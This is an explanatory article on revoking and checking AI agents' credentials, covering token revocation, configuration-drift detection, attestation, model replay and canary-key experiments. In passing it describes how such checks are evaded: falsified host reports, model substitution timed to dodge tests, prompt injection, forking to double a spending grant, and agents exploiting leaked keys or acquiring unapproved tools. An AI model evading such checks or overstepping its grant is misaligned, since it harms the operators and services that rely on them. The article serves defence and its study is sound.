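# Revocable credentials for AI agents, checked when the agent acts

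## Why a credential that was valid when issued may be wrong when used

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. It might look things up, place orders, move files or send messages. Most of those systems belong to somebody else, and their owners want to know on whose authority the agent acts. The agent therefore presents a credential, a signed or registered statement that it may do certain things or has certain properties. The party that granted the credential can revoke it, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

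Revoking a credential does not change the copy the agent holds, so a service cannot tell from the copy alone that it has been revoked. To find out, the service needs a status check, which tests whether the credential is still in force when the agent uses it. A service that skips the check, usually to save time, relies on the credential having been valid when the issuer granted it.

### The parties

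A company might buy its supplies through an AI purchasing agent. The company is the agent's operator, meaning it runs the agent and is responsible for what the agent does. The issuer, which grants the agent's credential and can withdraw it, is an identity provider, a firm whose business is vouching for accounts. The services are the sellers' ordering systems, which receive the agent's requests and decide whether to accept its credential.

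| Party | Information it holds | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its instructions, the results of its calls so far, a copy of the credential | Which calls to make, and when |
| Operator | The task it set, the agent's model and tools, the agent's logs | The agent's configuration and the machine it runs on |
| Issuer | What it granted, to whom, until when, and whether it has since withdrawn it | Granting, renewing and revoking the credential |
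| Service | The request in front of it and its own record of earlier requests | Whether to accept the request |

A seller that issues its own keys is both issuer and service. More often, the issuer is a separate party. The seller may then be the first to notice that an agent is sending nonsense orders, but it cannot revoke the credential. The issuer can revoke it but does not see the orders, and the seller's system has to carry out whatever the issuer decides. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the work in the same way, with records of identity and delegation supporting the decision and services enforcing the limits.

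Instead of using such a credential, the company could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) reject this arrangement for an agent that buys flights, because the money would depend on a model that may behave unexpectedly or be manipulated by an attack. They prefer that booking services store the card and that the agent present an authorisation with an explicit spending limit. Such an authorisation is also easier to revoke. The issuer can withdraw it if services check it, but once an agent has read a card number, the only sure way to prevent its use is to cancel the card.

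### What a signature and an expiry date prove

When a service receives a request, it has to determine who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. A credential can serve either purpose, or both.

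Most credentials rely on a digital signature. The issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It writes the credential (who the agent is, what it may do, and when the permission ends) and computes the signature from that exact text and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the text. The check fails if even one character has changed. To check the expiry date, the service compares the time written in the credential with its own clock.

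A service can check a credential's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. Because any client can do this independently, certificates can travel over untrusted networks and sit in unsecured storage, as Cooper (2008) points out in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, the internet standard for public-key certificates. But these checks cannot reflect anything the issuer learned after signing. A valid signature shows that the issuer granted the credential and that nobody has altered it since. A future expiry date shows that the issuer was willing, when signing, to let it run that long. Neither shows whether the issuer has since withdrawn the credential, so the service has to find that out from another source.

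An expiry date is in effect a prediction that the credential will stay accurate until then, and that prediction can be wrong. Cooper lists the ordinary reasons a certificate becomes invalid early: the holder changes name, an employee leaves the organisation, or someone steals, or may have stolen, the private key. An agent's credential needs to be withdrawn for one of three reasons: the agent misbehaves, its operator loses the standing to run it, or its configuration changes so much that the credential no longer describes it.

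There is reason to think the forecast is weaker for agents than for people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. It describes current mechanisms as authenticating the "container" and not the content, because they check a token or certificate but not the model's weights, its instructions or the purpose of its next call. An agent can therefore pass authentication and exceed its mandate a moment later. A status check does not solve this, because it gives the service only the issuer's latest decision. If the issuer has not yet noticed the problem, the credential will still be reported as valid.

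A status check corrects outdated information about a credential. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for transactions by people, organisations and agents. Each time a party relies on a credential, the protocol therefore checks how fresh the status information is before the transaction goes through.

### A revoked token and 7,200 calls

Suppose the purchasing agent makes two calls a second to sellers' systems to look up prices, check stock and place orders. Each call carries a credential called an access token, which lasts one hour.

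The effect of revoking a token depends on the token's design. OAuth 2.0 is a common web framework for letting one program use a person's account with another, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two token designs that it allows. A token can be a handle, which refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service has to query the issuer at every call. Or it can be self-contained, carrying all the information the service needs to make its decision. The sellers in this example accept self-contained tokens and validate them locally by checking the signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer.

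The issuer grants a token at nine o'clock. Seconds later the company sees that the agent is ordering the wrong goods and asks for revocation, and the issuer complies at once. In the issuer's records the token is dead. At the sellers nothing has happened. The signature is still good, the expiry time is still ten o'clock, and every call passes until then:

2 calls per second × 3,600 seconds = 7,200 calls

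The figure is a maximum. If the credential is revoked at half past nine, 3,600 calls remain, and many of them may only read a price. But local validation cannot let the harmless calls through while blocking the orders. The exposure window is the time between a revocation and the last moment at which any service still accepts the credential. In the original example, it is almost the full hour.

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) states the general rule that the number of unauthorised calls grows in proportion to the call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. Parakhin concedes that the arithmetic is elementary, but including speed in it is new. A person clicking about once a second makes 60 requests in a one-minute window, which most organisations could tolerate. Software making 100 calls a second makes 6,000 in that window, and at 10,000 calls a second it makes 600,000. Identity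 systems took their time limits from human users, and those limits can be far too long for an agent. Parakhin describes the underlying fault as one of caching, because a token is a cached copy of a permission that was valid when the token was issued.

Shortening the token's lifetime, which Lodderstedt and colleagues list as a design alternative, limits the problem but does not remove it. Five-minute tokens lower the ceiling from 7,200 calls to 600, because the agent must keep returning to the issuer for a new token and the issuer can decline. They also multiply the traffic to the issuer by twelve.

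Even that bound holds only if services check the token on every call. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), a paper on an agent communication protocol, cites a catalogued vulnerability in GitLab, a code-hosting platform, in which revoked access tokens kept working over long-lived connections. A service that checks a token only when a connection opens can keep accepting a revoked token until the connection closes.

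### From operating systems to AI agents

The problem predates today's agents by about half a century. Operating system designers in the 1960s and 1970s worked with capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that a system can take as "incontestable proof" of the right to use an object. Much of the appeal of capabilities is that one program can pass them to another, but they are hard to revoke once copies have spread. In *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974), Redell examined this conflict between distributing privileges freely and revoking them later, and proposed a scheme of sealed capabilities that made revocation possible.

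Public-key certificates extended this problem from single machines to networks. The standard certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988. To revoke a certificate, the issuer adds it to a signed list, which the issuer republishes at intervals and clients should check. Cooper notes that clients may not reliably learn of a revocation until the next list comes out, an hour, a day or a week later.

The OAuth revocation standard of 2013 lets an application notify the issuer that it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has logged out or uninstalled the application. Issuers may also invalidate tokens on their own initiative, but Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the specification is not generally meant to counter theft or abuse. When an agent misbehaves, the software that holds the token is what others want to stop, so nobody should count on it to request that the token be revoked.

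Research on the governance of AI agents arrived at revocation through work on identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session, carry an ID linked to information such as its documentation and past incidents. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that makes recommendations across many platforms malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. A service can revoke the agent's token and block its network address, but the agent can still turn to services it has not used before. Because a token belongs to one service, it does not help the others recognise the agent. With a common ID, several services could report the same agent to the organisation that runs it.

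South and colleagues designed a way for a user to delegate authority to an agent using existing web standards. The design has a token for the user, a token for the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and is signed by the user. The delegation token should state the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time or the web address that handles its revocation. They warn against letting an agent skip the full sign-in procedure at each service by presenting the delegation token directly, because this gives less assurance that the token is fresh. The sellers in the purchasing example have accepted much the same trade-off.

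In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define certification infrastructure as tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates for agents. The certificates might cover which tools an agent can reach, how much autonomy it has, or how it treats sensitive information. They leave the question of when an issuer should revoke a certificate to future research, and say only that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated as the agent continues to operate.

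### Revoking a credential and stopping a process

Revoking an agent's credential takes away authority that services would otherwise accept, while stopping the agent's program ends its computation. An operator will usually want both in an emergency, but either can happen without the other.

If the issuer revokes the purchasing agent's token but the process keeps running, the agent continues to plan and send orders, and sellers that check the token's status at every call refuse them. The agent can still use any other credentials it holds and work on data it has already fetched. If the operator instead kills the process without revoking the token, that program sends no more orders, but any person or program with a copy of the token can use it until it expires. Capability systems had this property by design. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* lists among their features that capabilities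 can be stored long-term and outlive the process that created them.

Revoking an agent's token and stopping its process may still not stop all of its work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local process exit. Before any of this, a queue on another machine had accepted a message, and a remote worker can still act on that message. In the purchasing example, it would be an order already waiting in a seller's queue when the company shut the agent down. Zhu and Wang explain that the exit shows only that one process has ended, and the revocation shows only that one named token no longer works under the issuer's rules. Neither shows that work a service accepted earlier has stopped.

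Only a party with control of the machine can stop the agent's process, whereas an issuer can revoke its credential without the operator's help. Chan and colleagues describe a malfunction scenario in which services report the agent and the organisation running it investigates and perhaps shuts it down, but they admit that such organisations could fail to respond. Revocation is most useful when the operator is absent, careless or hostile.

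*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent's registration have four possible states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an organisation can revoke the agent's authority but keep its records for a later audit.

All of this assumes that an agent has its own credential, and most do not. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others let them inherit the credentials of human staff. Revoking a shared key cuts off every agent and program that uses it, so an organisation that shares keys may be able to stop a single agent only by killing its process.

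## What the credential vouches for, and how a changed agent is detected

An issuer can vouch only for what it knew about an agent when it signed the credential. That might include the model and its version, the tools the agent can call, its standing instructions (the "system prompt", which the operator writes and the model reads before each task), its permissions, and who operates it. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, gives an example of a signed credential that also records benchmark scores of 0.785 out of 1 overall, 0.82 for planning, and 0.68 for operating-system tasks.

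A score like that applies to the configuration that was tested. If the operator swaps the model the next day, the signature is still valid, but the score describes the agent as it was before the swap. This is configuration drift, a change in an agent's model, tools, instructions or permissions after the issuer granted its credential. Ordinary software drifts too, but mostly when somebody deploys a new version, which gives the issuer an occasion to reassess it. Much of an agent's configuration can change without a deployment.

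| What the issuer vouches for | How it can change without a new deployment |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The operator changes a setting, or a provider alters a hosted model behind the same name |
| Tools | The agent adds a tool while running, or a supplier rewrites an existing one |
| Instructions | The operator edits the prompt, or the agent saves something it has read as a rule for later tasks |
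| Permissions | Somebody widens the folders or networks the agent can reach, or loosens an approval rule |
| Operator | Rarely: responsibility passes to another organisation |
| Test results | The record stays the same while the agent changes |

Tools are probably the least stable item that the credential vouches for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents increasingly find and combine these tools as they work.

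The other grounds for revocation, misbehaviour and an operator's loss of standing, require someone's judgement. Detecting drift looks easier to automate, since software can compare the current agent with the version that was certified.

### Binding a certificate to a list of tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) extends the X.509 certificate with a fingerprint of the agent's tools. The certificate names the agent, its issuer, its public key and its model, and limits what the agent may access and delegate. A manifest lists each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions.

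A hash is a short number that a public function computes from a text. With the function Zhou uses, SHA-256, the same text always gives the same 256-bit number, a change of one character gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The software first sorts the manifest's entries and writes them in a fixed format, so that mere reordering does not alter the result. It then computes:

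H_cert = SHA-256(manifest at certification)

H(t) = SHA-256(manifest at time t)

The service grants access only if H(t) = H_cert.

Suppose an issuer certifies an agent to generate code and run unit tests. While working, the agent acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, which lets it read pages written by strangers and send data out. Its key, its certificate's signature and the expiry date haven't changed, so an ordinary credential check passes. But the manifest now has three entries instead of two, so the hashes differ, and under Zhou's rule the service refuses the next request. Nobody has to notice the browser or revoke anything. To let the agent keep the browser, the operator must obtain a certificate that covers it.

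Verification runs in four phases, and the service refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. Chain integrity. The verifier follows the signatures from a trusted root issuer down to the agent and confirms that no certificate grants more than the one above it.
2. Capability binding. It hashes the current manifest and compares the result with the certified hash.
3. Trust constraints. It compares the sensitivity of what the agent is asking for with the limit in the certificate.
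4. Revocation. It asks whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate.

Only the last of these is a status check. Capability binding tests whether the certificate still describes the agent, whatever the issuer's records say.

The computation takes little time. Zhou reports that verification takes 97 microseconds, which covers the chain of signatures at roughly 33 microseconds each. Hashing a manifest of ten tools takes about 5 microseconds, and comparing two finished hashes takes less than a nanosecond. The full process, including logging, adds about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call that takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. However, Zhou's breakdown has no entry for the revocation lookup, which is the step most likely to need a network request.

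Zhou also staged seven attacks on a live pipeline of five agents, including an added tool, a tool with replaced code and a substituted model. The scheme, combined with Zhou's logging and replay checks, caught all seven, while standard OAuth checks caught none. It raised no false alarms across 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls. Nine further attacks failed in unit tests, but Zhou describes those tests as evidence that the algorithm is correct, not that it resists real attackers. I think the same caution applies to most of the live tests, because comparing configurations works only if the checker has the agent's actual configuration.

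The capability check covers only the agent's current manifest, so an agent that removes the browser before its next request matches again, unless somebody recorded the mismatch and revoked the certificate. Zhou states that the service will refuse every later request once an agent's hash has differed, but the four phases don't guarantee this.

### Who measures the agent

Detecting a change requires someone to supply the agent's current manifest. In a variant of Zhou's scheme that keeps the tool list private from outside services, the agent itself computes the manifest's hash and proves that it equals the certified one. The proof shows that the hashes match, but a dishonest agent could compute its hash from the old manifest.

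*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) addresses the same problem between organisations. In its design, the issuer writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's token. The agent's host (the machine that runs it) attaches a signed report of what is currently running to each request, and the receiving organisation compares that report with the token.

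In a simulation with five language models and about 75 trials per attack, the comparison stopped every silent model substitution. Without it, none were stopped, because the substitute model did the job. The comparison also raised the share of tampered system prompts stopped from 27% to 100%, and the share of poisoned tools stopped from 81% to 100%.

These perfect scores come from a simulation in which the checker could not receive false values, because it ran in a single process and compared the real values directly, without signed reports. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that in a real deployment a compromised host could falsify its report. The simulation also ran the check only when a request first entered the group of organisations, and did not repeat it for agents that the request reached later.

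How much this matters depends on who caused the drift. If a developer added a plugin and forgot to tell anyone, the host will still report accurately and the comparison will reveal the change. But an operator who secretly runs a cheaper model also controls the host, and can falsify its report. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) observes that most proposals for agent identity assume an honest host, and cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

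An alternative is to take evidence from outside the host. In a "web proof", a notary vouches for the transcript of an encrypted connection, so the host can show that an answer came from a particular model provider. The overhead is typically less than three times the cost of a direct call. The service must still trust the provider to run the model it names, and the host can still delay or withhold answers.

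### What the hash leaves out

Even an honest measurement covers only what is in the manifest. For an open-source tool, Zhou hashes the source code. For a closed tool, only the public description (its name, version and interface) is available to hash. If the coding agent's test runner is a hosted service, its supplier could start copying the agent's code to a third party without changing that description, and the hash would stay the same.

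*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that matching manifests are neither sufficient nor necessary for a grant of authority to remain valid. They aren't sufficient because an unchanged wrapper may now call a different remote program, and they aren't necessary because a new version of a tool may do exactly what the old one did.

Zhou concedes that when a manifest includes a broad tool, such as a command shell or code execution, it records the capability without limiting what the agent can do with it. For example, a coding agent with a shell and a network connection can download web pages without acquiring a browser. The scheme therefore gives the most control over agents with narrow tools.

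Zhou deliberately leaves memory and conversation out of the hash. An agent's tools determine what it can do and don't change often, so it is reasonable to require a new approval when they change. Conversation, memories and preferences change with every interaction, so including them in the hash would invalidate the certificate after each message. Zhou's certificate also has no field for the system prompt, although Nguyen and Husain's token has one.

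The exclusion is sensible but leaves a large gap, because stored text can redirect an agent as effectively as a new tool. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that saves untrusted tool output as a reusable rule. The rule then shapes the agent's actions, though its model and tools haven't changed. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, also leaves the agent's approved configuration unchanged. Nguyen and Husain's system stopped 51% of these attacks with no protection and 52% with every blocking check switched on.

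Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant stale into six overlapping classes:

- control state, such as the model, instructions or saved memory
- capability, such as a new tool or credential
- delegation to another agent
- the phase of the task
- trust context, when outside content becomes a lasting influence on the agent
- enforcement, such as a weaker sandbox or approval rule

A tool manifest mainly covers capability. Task phase would escape any fingerprint of the agent, however complete. When a coding agent moves from testing a change to pushing it to a shared repository, every component can be identical to the last bit, yet its next action has far greater consequences. (An approval can also go stale because the file or record it concerns has changed, which is a separate problem from drift in the agent.)

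### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces the host's own report with one that hardware signs. In a typical exchange, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, then signs a report containing those hashes and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved values. It also confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out an old report.

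*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that measures the agent's code, its models and the user's inputs in this way. The report also includes a hash of a public key, so the verifier can open a secure channel to the machine it has just checked. To save time, Omega stores its measurements and later measures only new components.

An attestation report describes an agent at the moment of measurement, but a minute later the agent may have loaded a tool or saved a rule. Checks made when a credential is issued have the same limit. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, an open-source system that inspects a program before giving it an identity, checking attributes such as its user account and the hash of its packaged software. That hash does not change if an agent fetches a tool after starting.

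*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to close this gap by attesting behaviour. Its system checks whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This could detect an agent that misbehaves even though its software is unchanged, if the job is specific enough to yield useful constraints.

A simpler remedy is to limit the age of the evidence. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) notes that RATS, the standard architecture for remote attestation, leaves the acceptable age to policy. In the design of *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), each attestation carries a signed expiry time, and the component that authorises actions rejects the attestation after that time. With a limit of five minutes, a change to the agent just after a measurement could go unnoticed for almost five minutes, much as a revoked five-minute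 token can keep working until it expires.

*Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) keeps a credential valid only while attestation continues to succeed. In the cloud version, a key service releases an agent's keys only if the measured environment matches the expected one, and a failed re-attestation revokes the credential. Services see an assurance level from 0, for keys held in software, to 3, for keys held in hardware that also isolates and measures the agent's software.

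A developer's laptop would typically reach level 2, where hardware protects the key but does not isolate the agent. This gives a service fairly good assurance that nobody has copied the key, but little information about what the agent is running. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

Attesting the machine does not show what the agent running on it is allowed to do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verifiers also need evidence of the agent's tools, data access and behavioural limits. Zhou adds that an agent can silently acquire tools even on attested hardware, which most hosted model services do not offer. An operator that calls a service without it might attest its own code but not the model that makes the decisions.

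### Replaying the model

Replay tests the model without special hardware. A verifier takes an input from the agent's log, runs the declared model on it with the same settings, and compares the result with the agent's original output. Zhou's main measure is the share of character positions at which the two outputs agree, and the agent's output fails if that share is below a threshold. Whoever sent the input signs a hash of it, so the agent cannot later invent an input that would make a bad output look legitimate.

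Detecting one of Zhou's seven live attacks required this test. The agent's certificate, tools and declared model were all in order, but it returned text supplied by an attacker. It scored 0.00 on replay, below the threshold of 0.85. The pipeline had already finished its run by then, so an issuer could use the result as grounds to revoke the credential, but not to block the action.

Replaying every call would cost about as much as the original work, so a verifier takes samples. Let p be the share of all prompts on which the running model would fail the comparison. The chance that it passes n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. If the verifier accepts a probability α of missing a worse model, the largest failure rate still compatible with n straight passes, written ε, satisfies:

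ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

At α = 0.05, passing all of 100 checks puts an upper bound of about 3% on an agent's failure rate, and passing all of 20 checks puts it at about 14%. At a 3% failure rate, an agent making 7,200 calls an hour could still fail on 216 of them.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The test prompts must be independent and come from the same mix as the agent's real work. An operator who can recognise a test can run the certified model for the test and another model the rest of the time. The bound also allows for a hidden behaviour triggered by fewer than 3% of prompts. The model must also stay the same after the test, since a hundred passes are no evidence that the same model is running the next day.

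An unchanged model must also be able to reproduce its own answers. Zhou repeatedly ran nine models from seven providers on the same prompts, with sampling randomness set to its minimum, and measured how closely each model's outputs matched across runs.

| Model | Average match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
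| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average. Replay can therefore distinguish Haiku 4.5 from a substitute quite well, but a rerun of Kimi K2.5 matches its original output only slightly better than another model's output would. Zhou lowers the threshold for prose to 0.10, below the cross-model average, so a typical substitute could pass.

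Noise also undermines the bound, which requires every check to pass. An honest model that fails 5% of its own replays would pass 100 in a row only about 0.6% of the time. The bound is therefore useful only for models and tasks that are very nearly deterministic.

To test replay against deliberate tampering, Zhou trained hidden behaviours into three open models. Replay with as few as ten prompts detected about 99% of the altered versions. But the training also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts, which had an average match of only 0.057 to the originals. Zhou leaves open whether replay would catch a subtler substitution.

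### Agents that modify, copy or restore themselves

Some agents rewrite their own code or instructions, try several variants and keep the ones that work. The issuer then has to decide which of the resulting programs, if any, inherits the original agent's authority.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with authority to spend 100 units that forks, or splits into two versions. Each version contains only a harmless edit and would pass an inspection on its own. But if both inherit the original grant, together they can spend 200 units.

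Matching code does not prove that an agent still has the authority it was granted. If an operator restores last month's version of an agent after it has spent its budget or the issuer has revoked it, the restored program's hash still matches the old approval.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep authority in a ledger outside the agent's control, separate from the description of its code. Every version receives a new serial number and a record of its parent. Its manifest has eight fields, among them hashes of the code, the skills, the choice of model, the memory policy and the enforcement settings. The ledger handles each kind of change differently:

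- When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old and activates the new in a single step, so the two never hold authority together.
- When an agent forks, the ledger retires it and divides what is left. If it has spent 40 of its 100 units, its successors share at most 60.
- When an operator restores an earlier version, the ledger treats it as a new one that needs fresh approval, and money already spent stays spent.

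No version can approve itself. The approval has to come from a party outside the control of whoever proposed the change.

The reference implementation made the expected decision in all 32 test cases on each of two simulated runtimes, and it recovered correctly from 16 staged crashes. It does not authenticate its callers, so a real deployment would have to add authentication. The guarantees also hold only if every consequential action passes through the ledger's check, since an agent with another way to spend money could ignore the limit.

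### How much change to tolerate

Requiring a fresh approval whenever a hash changes is the strictest policy, and it is easy to automate. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the computing time negligible at under 100 microseconds per operation. But Zhou also requires a person or organisation to explicitly reauthorise every change, which means 520 decisions a year for one agent and 52,000 for a hundred. Reviewers with that workload would probably start approving changes without reading them.

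Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and wildcard entries that accept, for instance, any 2.x release of a search tool. Both reduce work by removing some scrutiny, so the wildcard would also accept a compromised 2.1 release.

Zhang and Zhang would have the user settle the tolerance in advance, by fixing two limits when granting authority. The first, a "transition envelope", lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, however minor that action is. The second, an "effect ceiling", is the most the agent may ever do under the grant. If B is the ceiling and P_proposed is the authority proposed for the agent at some moment, the authority it actually gets is the overlap of the two:

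P = P_proposed ∩ B

For the coding agent, the envelope might allow new memories and minor tool updates but no new networked tools, and the ceiling might include editing the repository but not deploying software. Acquiring a browser would then suspend the grant, but learning a better way to run tests would not. Within the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink freely, and it can grow if the agent meets conditions fixed in the grant, such as passing certain tests. Evidence of good performance can never raise the ceiling, because the agent may have produced that evidence itself.

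Zhang and Zhang prove that no sequence of changes can make the agent's effects exceed the ceiling, as long as a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do. That condition could fail if a supplier quietly changes a closed tool. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often harmless changes would suspend a grant, or how often harmful ones would fail to.

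The envelope has the same weakness as a manifest hash, because the monitor can classify a change only after detecting it. The ceiling is more robust because even if the monitor misses a new memory or a changed prompt, the agent can misuse only the authority the user had already agreed to risk, as long as the monitor still judges each action correctly.

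## Who may revoke, and on what grounds

Several parties might judge that an agent has misbehaved or that its operator no longer deserves trust, and they have different evidence and interests. For the purchasing agent, they include the company that operates it, the employee who gave it the task (its user), the developer of its model, a platform that carries its requests to many sellers, an independent certifier and a public authority.

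| Party | Evidence it sees | What it can withdraw | Reason to act | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task and its results | Its own delegation to the agent | Limits its losses | The task stays unfinished |
| Operator | Instructions, logs and tool calls | Credentials it issued, and the agent's access to the rest | Limits its liability | Its own work stops, and it may have to admit a fault |
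| Model developer | Prompts and outputs, if it hosts the model | Access to the model | Protects its reputation | Loses a paying customer |
| Platform | The agent's traffic to many services | Its listing of the agent, or passage through its network | Serves the sites it protects | May block traffic those sites want |
| Independent certifier | Its own tests, and later reports | Its certificate | Keeps its other certificates credible | May lose fees |
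| Public authority | Incident reports, and records it can demand | A licence to operate | Protects the public | Takes the blame for an outage |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the user as the source of an agent's authority and lets the operator restrict it further. If the agent needs permission from both, either can end its authority without the other's consent. The other parties can withdraw only what they supply. If a model developer closes the company's account, the agent's credentials at the sellers stay valid, and the company can continue with another model unless the issuer treats the switch as configuration drift.

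A certifier that takes fees from the operators it certifies has a reason not to revoke. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks that could have revealed grounds to revoke. They also cite Edelman's finding that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites have more use for a certificate.

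A public authority does not depend on those fees, but it sees little of what agents do from day to day. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that would license an AI system for one purpose in one jurisdiction. To pass, the system must meet the regulator's threshold on each of five scores from 0 to 100: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A higher risk score must therefore mean less risk. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, drift in the model or a change in the rules, but it would still need somebody to report the incident.

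### From an alert to a revocation

Most evidence of misbehaviour is ambiguous. An order for 500 chairs could result from an attack, a bug or the opening of a new office. Defenders therefore like canary credentials, which are fake keys planted where an intruder might find them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any use should be a reliable sign of trouble.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether that holds for agents built on language models. The study compared three versions of a mock service with synthetic records, which anyone holding the right key could export. In the first, a debugging page leaked that key. The second had no such page. In the third, the page offered a canary key instead, and if a client used it, the gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes.

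A small model with 4 billion parameters attacked each version 20 times. It exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the others. Removing the leak was therefore enough to stop the exports, but the trap also let the gateway identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the trap page but presented a different, unrecognised credential. Ghifiardi had told the agents where to look, so the experiment tested whether they would exploit a known weakness. In an earlier trial, a 9.7-billion-parameter model found the leaked key and ignored every decoy beside it.

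Another test, on Google's cloud, covered the sequence from alert to refusal. Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid token, then had it log in to a decoy server.

1. The decoy server raised an alert.
2. An adapter confirmed that the alert came from the decoy's address, removed sensitive details and signed it.
3. The gateway checked the signature and rejected any alert that was a repeat or more than 30 seconds old.
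4. The gateway blocked the attacker's client, even though its token was still valid.

The first refused export came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This is a single measurement, but it shows that revocation need not be slow. Checking the alert matters as much as sending it quickly, since anyone who could forge one could use it to shut out a competitor's agent.

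In November 2026 Ghifiardi also ran groups of attacking agents against the service, alongside one legitimate agent. In one run, with the larger model, three of the five attackers used the canary key, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway served it. The gateway revoked each attacker's access the first time that attacker used the key and refused 58 later requests from the three, while the other agents kept their access. Those times mostly measure how long the agents took to try the key, not how long the gateway took to react.

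The run does not show that revocation saved the records, either. All 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist, so they would have failed anyway. A safety guard in the test software also blocked 19 of one agent's 40 calls.

In a separate run with the smaller model, the gateway revoked the legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. In the larger model's run, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the first refutes the assumption that only intruders touch a canary.

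Even a low error rate could matter, because most agents are presumably legitimate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are hostile, that 95% of the hostile ones take the bait and that 1% of the others do:

hostile agents caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

legitimate agents caught: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9

Slightly more than half of the revocations would then be wrongful.

### Suspending first

Ghifiardi concludes that use of a canary is strong but not conclusive evidence, and recommends narrow, reversible responses. The 15-minute block in the experiments is, strictly speaking, a suspension, because it expired on its own.

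The case for suspending first comes down to the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that a suspected agent is hostile, H the harm a hostile agent would do during an investigation, and C the cost of interrupting a legitimate one for the same time. Suspension is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If the possible harm is nine times the harm that an interruption would do to a legitimate operator (C), a 10% suspicion is enough to justify the interruption. Permanent revocation requires stronger evidence because C is higher when the operator has to obtain a new credential and perhaps redo the work.

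The four registration states described earlier (registered, active, suspended and retired) fit this sequence. A registered agent is in the issuer's records but has no authority until the issuer makes it active. An alert moves it to suspended, and an investigation then either returns it to active or moves it to retired. A service should refuse a suspended or retired agent, but the operator needs to know which state applies, because it might hold pending orders during a suspension and would have to reassign them after a retirement.

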